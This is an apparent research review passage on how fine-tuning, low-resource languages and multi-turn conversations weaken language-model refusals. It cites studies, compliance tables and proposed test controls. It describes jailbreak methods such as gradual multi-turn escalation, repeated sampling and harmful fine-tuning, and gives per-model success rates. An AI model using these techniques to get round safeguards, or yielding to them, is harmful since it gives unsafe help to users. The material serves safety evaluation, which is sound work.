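### French data and a smaller multilingual model

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine ways of weakening their safeguards, including harmful training in French. It scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The average was 0.76 after French training, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 after two standard kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

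StrongREJECT's requests are in English, so this result clearly shows that an English test can detect damage from French data, but not how the models would respond in French. The averages don't measure how much refusal eroded, because they describe the models only after training, and some already scored high before it. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64. For each model, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful version they found across many training settings, excluding any whose general ability dropped by more than 10%, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to the result of a typical training run.

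Harmful training can also cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behavior that spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied this in Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. It reports that after harmful training in English, emergent misalignment appeared in all eight languages tested: English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. It was strongest in languages where the models' internal activations overlapped most with a shared "misalignment direction", which resembles the shared refusal direction that Wang and colleagues found.

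This supports the idea that harmful training acts on something the languages share, though to different degrees. It is weaker evidence about refusal tests, because a model can start giving misaligned answers to ordinary questions and still refuse harmful ones as often as before.

### Adding refusals in one language

If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, training it to refuse in English should also make it refuse in Slovenian. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this with RefusEU, a new dataset in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and training teaches the model to prefer the refusal.

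The experiments began with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters whose refusals other developers had already removed. On average, these models complied with 59.4% and 67.9% of the harmful requests, respectively. The researchers trained them on 2,889 examples per language and tested them on 1,400 other requests in each language. The table compares the results with those of Meta's original models, which still had their refusals.

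| Test language | 8B, original (%) | 8B, English training (%) | 70B, original (%) | 70B, English training (%) | 70B, training in all 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Italian | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.29 | 3.65 | 0.86 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 2.04 | 3.29 | 2.12 | 0.55 |
| Slovak | 12.15 | 3.63 | 2.43 | 13.54 | 0.71 |
| Slovenian | 33.65 | 2.09 | 7.43 | 19.80 | 1.47 |
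| Latvian | 34.55 | 6.16 | 5.64 | 7.50 | 1.13 |

Training in English worked surprisingly well for the smaller model, which complied with at most 6.2% of harmful requests in any language. In Slovenian and Latvian, the retrained model was much safer than Meta's original. The larger model refused nearly everything in English but still answered about a fifth of the harmful requests in Slovenian.

If a developer had gone from Meta's 70B model to the English-trained one, an English regression test would have shown compliance falling by 3.2 points, which looks like an improvement. But compliance would have risen by 12.4 points in Slovenian and 11.1 in Slovak. Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, but the cause is different here, because someone first removed the refusals and the English training then failed to restore them in every language.

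The paper concludes that English training alone doesn't ensure safety in other languages. That fits the results for the 70B model but not the 8B model. In the 8B model, average compliance was 2.5% after English training and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages with 12 times as much data. The paper also describes the 12-language mix as the best for both models, but the averages support this only for the 70B model.

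The language of the replies may explain part of the difference. After English training, the share of the smaller model's replies that were in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It had probably learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request. The larger model nearly always replied in the user's language, so it had to refuse in Slovenian, for instance, after seeing examples only in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the other models that the RefusEU researchers tested, almost always refused with the same English sentence, which is safe but not much use to someone who doesn't read English.

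The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. These are some of the compliance rates:

| Training language | Tested in English (%) | Italian (%) | Polish (%) | Slovak (%) | Latvian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 2.86 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 6.16 |
| French | 1.14 | 13.36 | 2.26 | 1.87 | 7.30 |
| Italian | 3.71 | 4.71 | 9.00 | 25.32 | 25.75 |
| Polish | 12.00 | 7.21 | 3.43 | 8.51 | 19.64 |
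| Latvian | 35.00 | 18.07 | 33.00 | 18.39 | 8.07 |

Training on English refusals carried over to the other languages better than training on Latvian refusals did. Latvian training cut compliance with harmful requests from 53.9% to 8.1% in Latvian but left it at 35.0% in English, so an English test would have greatly understated how well the training worked for Latvian speakers. After Italian training, compliance was 3.7% in English, but the model still answered a quarter of the harmful requests in Slovak and Latvian, so an English test would have overstated the training's effect in those languages.

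The researchers report that refusals carry over best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Relatedness explains only some of the results in the table. French training worked much better in Polish than in Italian, although French and Italian are closely related.

All of these figures come from harmful requests. The researchers checked general knowledge, which barely changed, and fluency, but didn't test for over-refusal. The refusals that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado supplied sharply increased over-refusal in Mistral, so some of the very low rates here may also have come with more of it.

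### When copied refusals made models less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to teach three smaller "student" models to refuse like a safer model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They trained the students to imitate o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive requests from XSafety. They call this distillation, but the students learned only from the text of the replies, not from output probabilities as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's version.

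The researchers tested the students on MultiJail before and after training. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, and the compliance rate is the share labelled unsafe. The overall compliance rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% in Llama-3-8B.

Llama's increase is probably noise, because compliance ended slightly below the original 12.5% in three of four repeat training runs. The other two increases remained over five runs, with averages of 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Compliance also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B and 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B, but by only 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

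The published breakdown has three groups of three languages and no separate figure for English. But MultiJail has the same number of requests in each of its ten languages, so the English rate can be estimated from the others:

English = 10 × overall − 3 × (high + medium + low)

For Gemma before training, that is 10 × 5.0 − 3 × (2.9 + 5.6 + 7.2) = 2.9%.

| Student, before → after | English, estimated (%) | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (%) | Arabic, Korean, Thai (%) | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (%) |
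|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9 → 16.8 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0 → 8.8 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 → 3.8 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

The estimates are rough because the formula magnifies rounding errors, which could shift each estimate by about a point. The published Qwen figures also contain a small arithmetic error. For Llama, only 9 of 314 English replies (2.9%) in another set from the paper were unsafe, well below the estimate.

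Gemma's rise of about 14 points in English is too large for these problems to explain, so an English test would have detected it. In Qwen, English compliance seems to have stayed flat or fallen, while compliance in the low-resource group rose by 6.1 points. An English test would probably have missed that rise. However, a developer who tolerates rises of up to 10 points would have accepted the model even after testing it in all ten languages.

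In Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, Qwen's unsafe replies became more common and its invalid replies became less common by a similar amount. The rise in unsafe replies therefore isn't simply a loss of refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had become more fluent in these languages and was using that fluency to give harmful answers.

They offer three explanations for the overall loss of safety. The first is that many of o1-mini's replies weren't plain refusals. Another model classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which engage with a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. An example would be a careful answer to a question about a controversial historical figure. The second is that the students copied and magnified o1-mini's occasional failures. The third is that narrow training made the students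 forget earlier skills, including safety.

To test the first explanation, the researchers trained the students again on only the simple refusals.

| Student | Compliance, original (%) | After all replies (%) | After simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, so the content of the replies matters. Forgetting seems a weaker explanation for these two models, because their scores on a math test fell about as much with simple refusals as with the full set, even though their safety improved. Gemma still got worse, so something else must have contributed in its case.

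However, the experiment can't separate the first two explanations. The filter also removed the remaining 9.7% of replies, including invalid and unsafe ones, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping o1-mini's mistakes.

About a third of this "refusal training" was training in how to answer sensitive questions. This makes the experiment more similar to the ones with harmless data than you would expect from the title, and its result less surprising.

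### Why harmful and harmless data can have different effects

Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to weaken refusals in every language, while fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them in one language but not in English. These findings are compatible. Harmful data directly trains the model to answer when it should refuse, so it strongly affects whatever controls that choice. With harmless data, any loss of refusals is a side effect and could easily depend on the language of the data.

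The size of the shift could also explain part of the difference. The earlier threshold calculation for Gemma-2-9B, which assumed an equal shift in every language, gives a different pattern when the shift is larger.

| Language | Refusal before, measured (%) | Erosion with a shift of 0.5, calculated (points) | Erosion with a shift of 3, calculated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.9 | 4.2 | 81.2 |
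| Swahili | 86.2 | 14.0 | 83.4 |
| Burmese | 54.9 | 19.6 | 54.7 |

With the large shift, refusals fall by nearly the same amount in English and Swahili, and they fall least in Burmese because it started with the fewest. The same mechanism can therefore reduce refusals unevenly across languages when the shift is small and by similar amounts when it is large.

There is some evidence for this. Harmful training appears to weaken refusals more than harmless training does. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 on StrongREJECT after harmful training and 0.35 after harmless training. When Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on Portuguese, refusals eroded unevenly at the mild setting and about equally at the strong one.

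But an equal shift can't fully explain these results, because it would keep the languages in the same order of compliance. In Poppi and colleagues' Qwen model, Bengali went from the highest compliance of the five languages before training to the lowest afterwards. The model's weaker Bengali may account for some of that, but the English data probably also did less damage to refusals in Bengali. The Gemma-3-4B results are even harder to explain, since an equal shift would have moved English and Portuguese in the same direction.

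A partly shared mechanism fits the evidence better. Some of what makes a model refuse would serve every language, and some would serve only one or a few. Harmful training would damage the shared part badly enough to show up in an English test, while harmless training in Portuguese could mostly affect the Portuguese part. The RefusEU results also suggest partial sharing, since Latvian refusals carried over to English only in part.

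This is still an inference from separate experiments. Poppi and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Hawkins and colleagues' nine-language experiments used models with at most 4 billion, so size or model family could explain some of the difference. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on harmful data and another on harmless data in the same languages, then compare each copy's refusals in each language before and after training.

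## Whether a first-turn refusal lasts through a conversation

Models often refuse a harmful request and then help with it a message or two later. In *TAF-MED* (2026), Jamil and Schmitt held 4,000 three-turn medical conversations with eight models. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. A single-turn test would have missed all of these failures. However, the study tested each model only as released, so it compares short and long conversations but not models before and after fine-tuning. There is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning makes models stop refusing sooner.

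### Three turns about medication

In each of the 500 scenarios, the user first describes a serious illness, plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication. In the next two messages, the user pursues the same aim in different words. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two physicians reviewed them all. Jamil and Schmitt fixed the user's messages in advance, so every model received the same ones, but each conversation also contained the model's own earlier replies.

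GPT-4o labelled every reply as safe, leaky or unsafe. A safe reply refuses, explains the risks or refers the user to a professional. A leaky reply reveals relevant information about medication without recommending anything. An unsafe reply recommends or confirms a drug, gives a dose, suggests a usable alternative or helps the user obtain medication, even if it includes a warning. The last column of the table gives the share of safe first replies that were followed by an unsafe reply, which Jamil and Schmitt call collapse.

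| Model | Unsafe, turn 1 (%) | Unsafe, turn 2 (%) | Unsafe, turn 3 (%) | Unsafe in any turn (%) | Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 40.4 | 21.4 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
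| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 79.5 |
| All models | 26.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 61.4 |

Altogether, 2,864 conversations (71.6%) contained an unsafe reply. In 1,054 of them the first reply was unsafe, so a single-turn test would have found only 37% of these conversations. Another 1,789 began with a safe reply and 21 with a leaky one.

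Of the 1,789 collapses, 1,565 happened at the second turn, so a single follow-up message would have revealed most of them. A test that scored only the final reply would have missed more, because 495 conversations with an unsafe second reply ended with a safe one.

The true collapse rate is probably a little higher than 61.4%. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations, and GPT-4o matched their agreed label for 94.3% of the replies. But in that sample, the collapse rate was 60.1% using the physicians' labels and 54.7% using GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was much less reliable on leaky replies, which the main figures don't count as unsafe. Counting them would raise the overall collapse rate to 70.7%.

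The collapse rate also depends on how the follow-up is worded. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share with an unsafe second reply ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% across the seven types of follow-up. A different mix of follow-ups would have given a different overall rate for the same models.

### What a rank correlation of 0.81 means

Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by collapse rate. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The formula is:

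ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Grok, the two Claude models and GPT-5.4 each have the same rank in both lists, so their d is 0. The other four models each move by two places, so Σd² is 4 × 2² = 16 and ρ is 1 − 96 ÷ 504 = 0.81.

A single-turn test would therefore be a reasonable way to choose the safest model from this group. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 almost tied on first replies, at 20.0% and 20.4%, while their collapse rates were 48.5% and 67.4%. A single-turn test can also rank two models in the wrong order. A developer who rejected any model with more than 30% unsafe first replies would accept Gemini 2.5 Pro and reject GPT-5.4 Mini, although Gemini gave unsafe guidance in 97.2% of its conversations and Mini in 80.8%.

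The correlation also rests on only eight models, and by a standard approximation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.97. The collapse rates cover different scenarios for different models. Llama 4 Maverick gave a safe first reply in only 219 of its 500 conversations, compared with 418 for Grok, so Llama's rate covers only the minority of scenarios it handled safely at first.

A developer running a regression test, unlike one ranking models, needs to know whether later refusals weaken when the first ones do. A correlation across eight separate models can't rule out the possibility that fine-tuning makes second replies less safe while leaving first replies unchanged.

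### Cisco's studies of open and closed models

Cisco, which sells products for testing and protecting AI models, has published two comparisons of single prompts with conversations. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues tested each of eight open-weight models with 1,024 single adversarial prompts and with conversations that averaged five to ten turns. On average, 13.1% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 64.2% of the conversations. Chang and colleagues write that conversations succeeded two to ten times as often, but their reported rates give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

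Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, extended the comparison to 15 closed models, using 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attempts in total. These are nine of the results:

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded (%) | Multi-turn attempts that succeeded (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 | +54.2 |
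| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 | −26.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 | −34.7 |

All three Amazon Nova models did worse in the single-turn test than in the multi-turn test. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, although about a third of the single prompts succeeded against it. A developer who relied on the single-turn test would have greatly overestimated how vulnerable it is in conversations.

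The Nova results also suggest a problem with the comparison. Many of the single prompts already contained adversarial techniques, and Nova may be weak against some of those. The 2025 study has a similar problem, because Chang and colleagues drew the single prompts at random from a private database but built the conversations around a separate list of 96 harmful aims. The differences therefore mix the effect of a longer conversation with the effect of different requests. One older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both wrote the attacker's messages and judged the replies in that study.

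Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. In the 2025 report, it ran the tests with one of its own products and urged organizations to adopt security products. Its summary of the 2026 study promotes another Cisco product. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't repeat the 2025 tests because the prompts are private.

Both studies measure the gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates, not how fine-tuning changes that gap. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, and eight of their 15 models exceed that threshold before any fine-tuning. In the two Grok rows, turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, cut the multi-turn rate by 45 points. If this setting changed between the two runs of a regression test, the difference could obscure the effect of fine-tuning.

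An average gap between single-turn and multi-turn results can also come mostly from one category of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorized payments. In one category, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. In the other six categories combined, 18 of about 34,000 multi-turn attempts and 9 of about 36,000 single-turn attempts succeeded. These figures count payments, not refusals, but they're a good reason to report results separately for each type of conversation.

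### More turns also mean more tries

The main objection to such comparisons is that a conversation gives the user several chances to get an answer. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a request it usually refuses will sometimes succeed on a second or third try, even if the conversation itself doesn't weaken the refusal. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes the same point about rival attack methods, some of which may score higher only because they make more attempts.

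Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose p is 13%. The chance of a refusal is then 0.87 on each try, and the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.87⁵, or about 0.50. Five separate tries would therefore get at least one answer about 50% of the time, and ten would get one about 75% of the time.

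Cisco's average for single prompts against open models was 13.1%, and repeated tries could explain most of the 64.2% it measured in conversations if every request had the same chance of success. The formula assumes this, so it gives a ceiling. If a model always answered 13% of the requests and never answered the rest, the rate would stay at 13% however often someone asked. The table applies the formula to each model's single-prompt rate.

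| Model | Single prompts, measured (%) | Five tries, ceiling (%) | Ten tries, ceiling (%) | Conversations, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.4 | 28.0 | 48.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4 | 28.0 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4 | 32.0 | 53.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7 | 49.3 | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3 | 56.5 | 81.1 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 59.9 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1 | 63.1 | 86.4 | 79.7 |
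| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0 | 71.1 | 91.6 | 92.8 |

For Phi-4, Qwen3, Llama and Mistral, the conversations succeeded more often than even ten independent tries could, so repetition alone can't explain the difference, though easier requests in the conversations could. For GPT-OSS, GLM and DeepSeek, repetition could explain the whole difference. The success rate of conversations with Gemma was well below the maximum possible with five independent tries, so they may have been less effective than asking again from scratch.

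Repeating a request can produce a harmful reply even when a single try does not. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, unchanged, 100 times each. With one try per request, their strictest judge found no harmful replies. With 100, it found at least one for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because it accepted incoherent replies that contained no refusal.

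Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 plain requests to one model 50 times each, using a high sampling temperature to vary the replies. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate attack methods had reached 88% on this model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Still, a method that needs 50 tries should be compared with sending the plain request 50 times rather than once.

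In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for 49 tries rose with the temperature. The single-try average did not show a change in how the successes were spread across requests. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. For example, a model might always answer the same 20% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and have a 20% chance of answering any of them afterwards. A test with one try per request would show 20% compliance both times. With five tries, the share of requests answered at least once would rise from 20% to 67%.

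### Two controls

Testers can separate the effect of a conversation from that of extra tries by sending the original request alone, as many times as the conversation has turns, and counting it as answered if any reply complies. If a model answers 60% of requests in five-turn conversations and 55% in five separate tries, the conversation itself adds only 5 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, with the same settings and number of replies. Chang and colleagues list repeated single prompts as future work, so Cisco's 2025 figures lack this control.

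Repeated sampling doesn't deal with changes in wording. A conversation may end with a message that the model would have answered anyway, so the tester also needs to send that same message with no history. The effect of the history, H, is then:

H = C(final request after the conversation) − C(final request alone)

TAF-MED has neither control. Jamil and Schmitt set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, which makes a model's replies nearly repeatable, so luck probably explains little of the rise at the second turn. The new wording could explain much more. Sending the follow-ups alone wouldn't be a fair test, because the study counts general information about a drug as unsafe only when the user has announced a plan to self-treat. A better control would put the illness, the plan and the follow-up question into one message.

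When researchers keep the final request the same, the earlier conversation can raise or lower compliance. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real cybersecurity questions, including 50 that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The models fully answered 75.3% of those 50 when asked with no prior conversation. The rate fell to 57.8% after a prepared history in which the assistant had refused the same question, and rose to 81.0% after one in which it had agreed. On a broader set of 75 questions, a longer dialogue that worked through the task in stages lowered the rate of full answers from 74.2% to 57.2%.

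*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) combined the two controls by sending each final request ten times alone and ten times after each kind of earlier turn. The 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a real institution, which models often decline to give. After refusing a larger version of the request, Claude Opus 5 agreed to the smaller one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when the smaller request came alone. With the same history, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A harmless question beforehand lowered agreement in all nine models. These requests were mild, and when Opus 5 was tested on requests from public benchmarks that it had refused, its agreement instead fell by 13.3 points.

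An early refusal can therefore make later refusals more likely, in which case the turns of a conversation aren't independent tries. Jordan cites Singhania and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded in 6.6% of the conversations that opened with a refusal and 54.7% of the others. Some of that difference probably comes from the requests themselves, since the most blatant ones are more likely to be refused at the start and throughout. The 6.6% is also far below TAF-MED's 61.4%, so neither figure can be generalized to all conversations.

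For a regression test, the developer would run both controls before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model answers 10% of the final requests when they are sent alone and 30% when they follow a conversation. If fine-tuning raises these rates to 25% and 45%, the difference H is still 20 points, and a single-turn test with the same requests would detect the full 15 points of erosion. If the rates become 10% and 45%, H rises to 35 points, and the single-turn test would not detect the erosion.

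Some developers already test both formats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 60 single-turn conversations and 40 multi-turn conversations, averaging three turns, for each category of harm. Human annotators labelled how harmful each user message was, so testers could easily pick out the most harmful message and also send it alone.

### Does training against single-turn attacks carry over?

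Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist single-turn attacks. That training, known as circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activations on harmful requests until they are perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the reply. It is also meant to keep the activations on harmless requests the same.

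Bullwinkel and colleagues ran up to 20 automated conversations for each of ten harmful aims, moving gradually from harmless questions towards the aim. The conversations succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the model hardened with circuit breakers. With at most 200 conversations per model, that 10-point difference could easily be mostly chance. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, several kinds of single-turn attack had succeeded against the hardened model only 3.8% of the time on average. A model developer who looked only at the 3.8% figure would greatly overestimate how well the training protects the model in conversations.

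The 3.8% and 54.2% figures are hard to compare because they come from different requests and judges, and the attacker in the conversations had up to ten turns and could backtrack and retry up to ten times. By the formula above, 20 independent tries at 3.8% could reach 54%, so extra tries could in principle explain the whole gap. But extra tries can't explain why the hardened model did only slightly better than the original in the conversations, since both models faced the same limits.

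The conversation history also seems to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges, with more than 99% accuracy. They then gave the model the final, harmful reply from each of five successful conversations, preceded by more or less of that conversation. As they included more turns, the classifier usually labelled less of the reply as harmful, with the sharpest drop often between one turn and two. The reply stayed the same, so only the history could have caused the change. This resembles the low harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

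When the researchers put the whole conversation into a single message, the results were nearly identical. The content of the earlier messages seems to matter more than the number of turns, so a single-turn test with realistic context might detect some of the same failures. This evidence is weak because it comes from five conversations chosen for their success. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so it may have reacted to features of the conversations unrelated to harm.

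*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models that handle both images and text. Two models given safety training on single-turn examples scored 73.2 and 73.5 for safety on single turns, but 26.9 and 23.8 in conversations. All four scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they show the gap between the two formats but not how fine-tuning changed it. Training on multi-turn examples improved safety in both formats.

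## How conversational harmful-request sets are made

A single-turn test set is a list of requests, but a conversational set also needs the user's later messages, which depend on the model's last reply to make sense. People can write those messages, a model can write them in advance, a second model can write them during the test, or a program can sample many possible continuations. None of the studies below measured whether fine-tuning for an ordinary task weakens refusals, so they are useful here mainly for their test designs and the differences in refusal levels they found.

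### Messages written by people

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers talk to four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had trained to resist adversarial prompts. The testers had 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. If one tester got only a partial answer, another started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the conversations the reviewers approved.

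People succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of the requests, depending on the version. The pooled success rate of six automated methods was 20 to 65 percentage points lower on the three versions where the researchers could run them. The comparison favors the people because they could use several turns, while every automated method had to succeed in one. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.6% had more than one turn.

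The set that Li, Han and colleagues published contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages. Their reported success rates imply about 700 successes, so roughly a quarter are missing. They removed sensitive and export-controlled material, much of it about biological, chemical and computer security, so the set has few examples of some of the harms that developers worry about most. They also deleted every model reply, so other developers can resend the user messages but can't reproduce the original conversations.

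### Conversations fixed in advance

Human testers are expensive, so Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used language models to write the user's turns and built a much larger set. It has 10,389 scripts of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. The researchers tested each candidate script on several open models and kept it if it stayed close in meaning to the original aim and succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. Another model rewrote borderline scripts, and the researchers tested them again.

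With one try per script, success rates against five models ranged from 67.7% to 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and from 26.6% to 80.4% with GPT-4o-mini. The two judges disagreed most about a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (83.3% against 26.6%), where human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard far more often than with GPT-4o-mini. A smaller set of 880 scripts, made the same way, succeeded against GPT-5 in 32.4% or 54.9% of cases, depending on the judge. The scripts can also measure the effect of a defense. Their success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 62.1% to 18.1% when the researchers added an adapter fine-tuned to resist multi-turn attacks.

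Filtering by success also changed the mix of subjects. Regulated advice, such as medical or financial, rose from 8.2% of the original aims to 24.8% of the finished set, while fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. An average compliance rate on *MultiBreak* therefore gives extra weight to subjects where the filtering models were weak.

This kind of filter can distort a regression test if the developer applies it to the original model. Suppose the original has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 scripts, and the developer keeps the 30 it answers. If the developer also uses the filtering run as the "before" result, the original scores 100%. A fine-tuned model that behaves identically would score about 30% on those scripts and look much safer. Running the original again on the kept scripts removes this error, but they will still be better at exposing the original's weaknesses than any introduced by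 fine-tuning.

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, each 3 to 10 turns long. Annotators wrote them while talking to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, and experts reviewed each conversation twice. The set fixes those three models' replies as well as the user's messages, so a model under test receives the replies as though they were its own.

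The researchers tested 19 models this way. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 10. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-rated reply, and a score below 7 counted as a successful attack. Baichuan2-7B-Chat did worst, with attacks succeeding in 69.6% of conversations. For one type of attack, scores dropped clearly after the fourth turn. The tested models' own earlier concessions can't have caused this drop, because the conversation history contained none of their replies.

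### Messages written during the test

MM-ART, the method that Singhania and colleagues developed at Amazon, fixes only the opening message of each conversation. There are 1,485 opening messages: 117 that people wrote for the study, 178 from MultiJail and 1,190 that language models generated. After each reply, the model Mixtral-8x7B reads the conversation and writes the next user message, until the conversation has five turns. Mixtral works only in English, so Amazon Translate converts its messages into the test language and the replies back into English. The researchers didn't filter the follow-ups or check that they stayed relevant, and they list that as future work.

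Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, also used a simulated user, but let the conversation branch. The model under test wrote two replies to an opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on. After 11 generated messages, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations with six replies each. Because the number of conversations doubles with each message, they did not branch the longer ones, which ran to 51 replies. They judged each reply separately with Llama Guard 4.

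| Model | Opening request | Unsafe, 1st reply (%) | Unsafe, 6th reply (%) | Unsafe, 51st reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 10 | 54 | 72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 0 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 0 | 57 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 0 | 39 | 56 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 15 | 62 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 0 | 48 | 64 |

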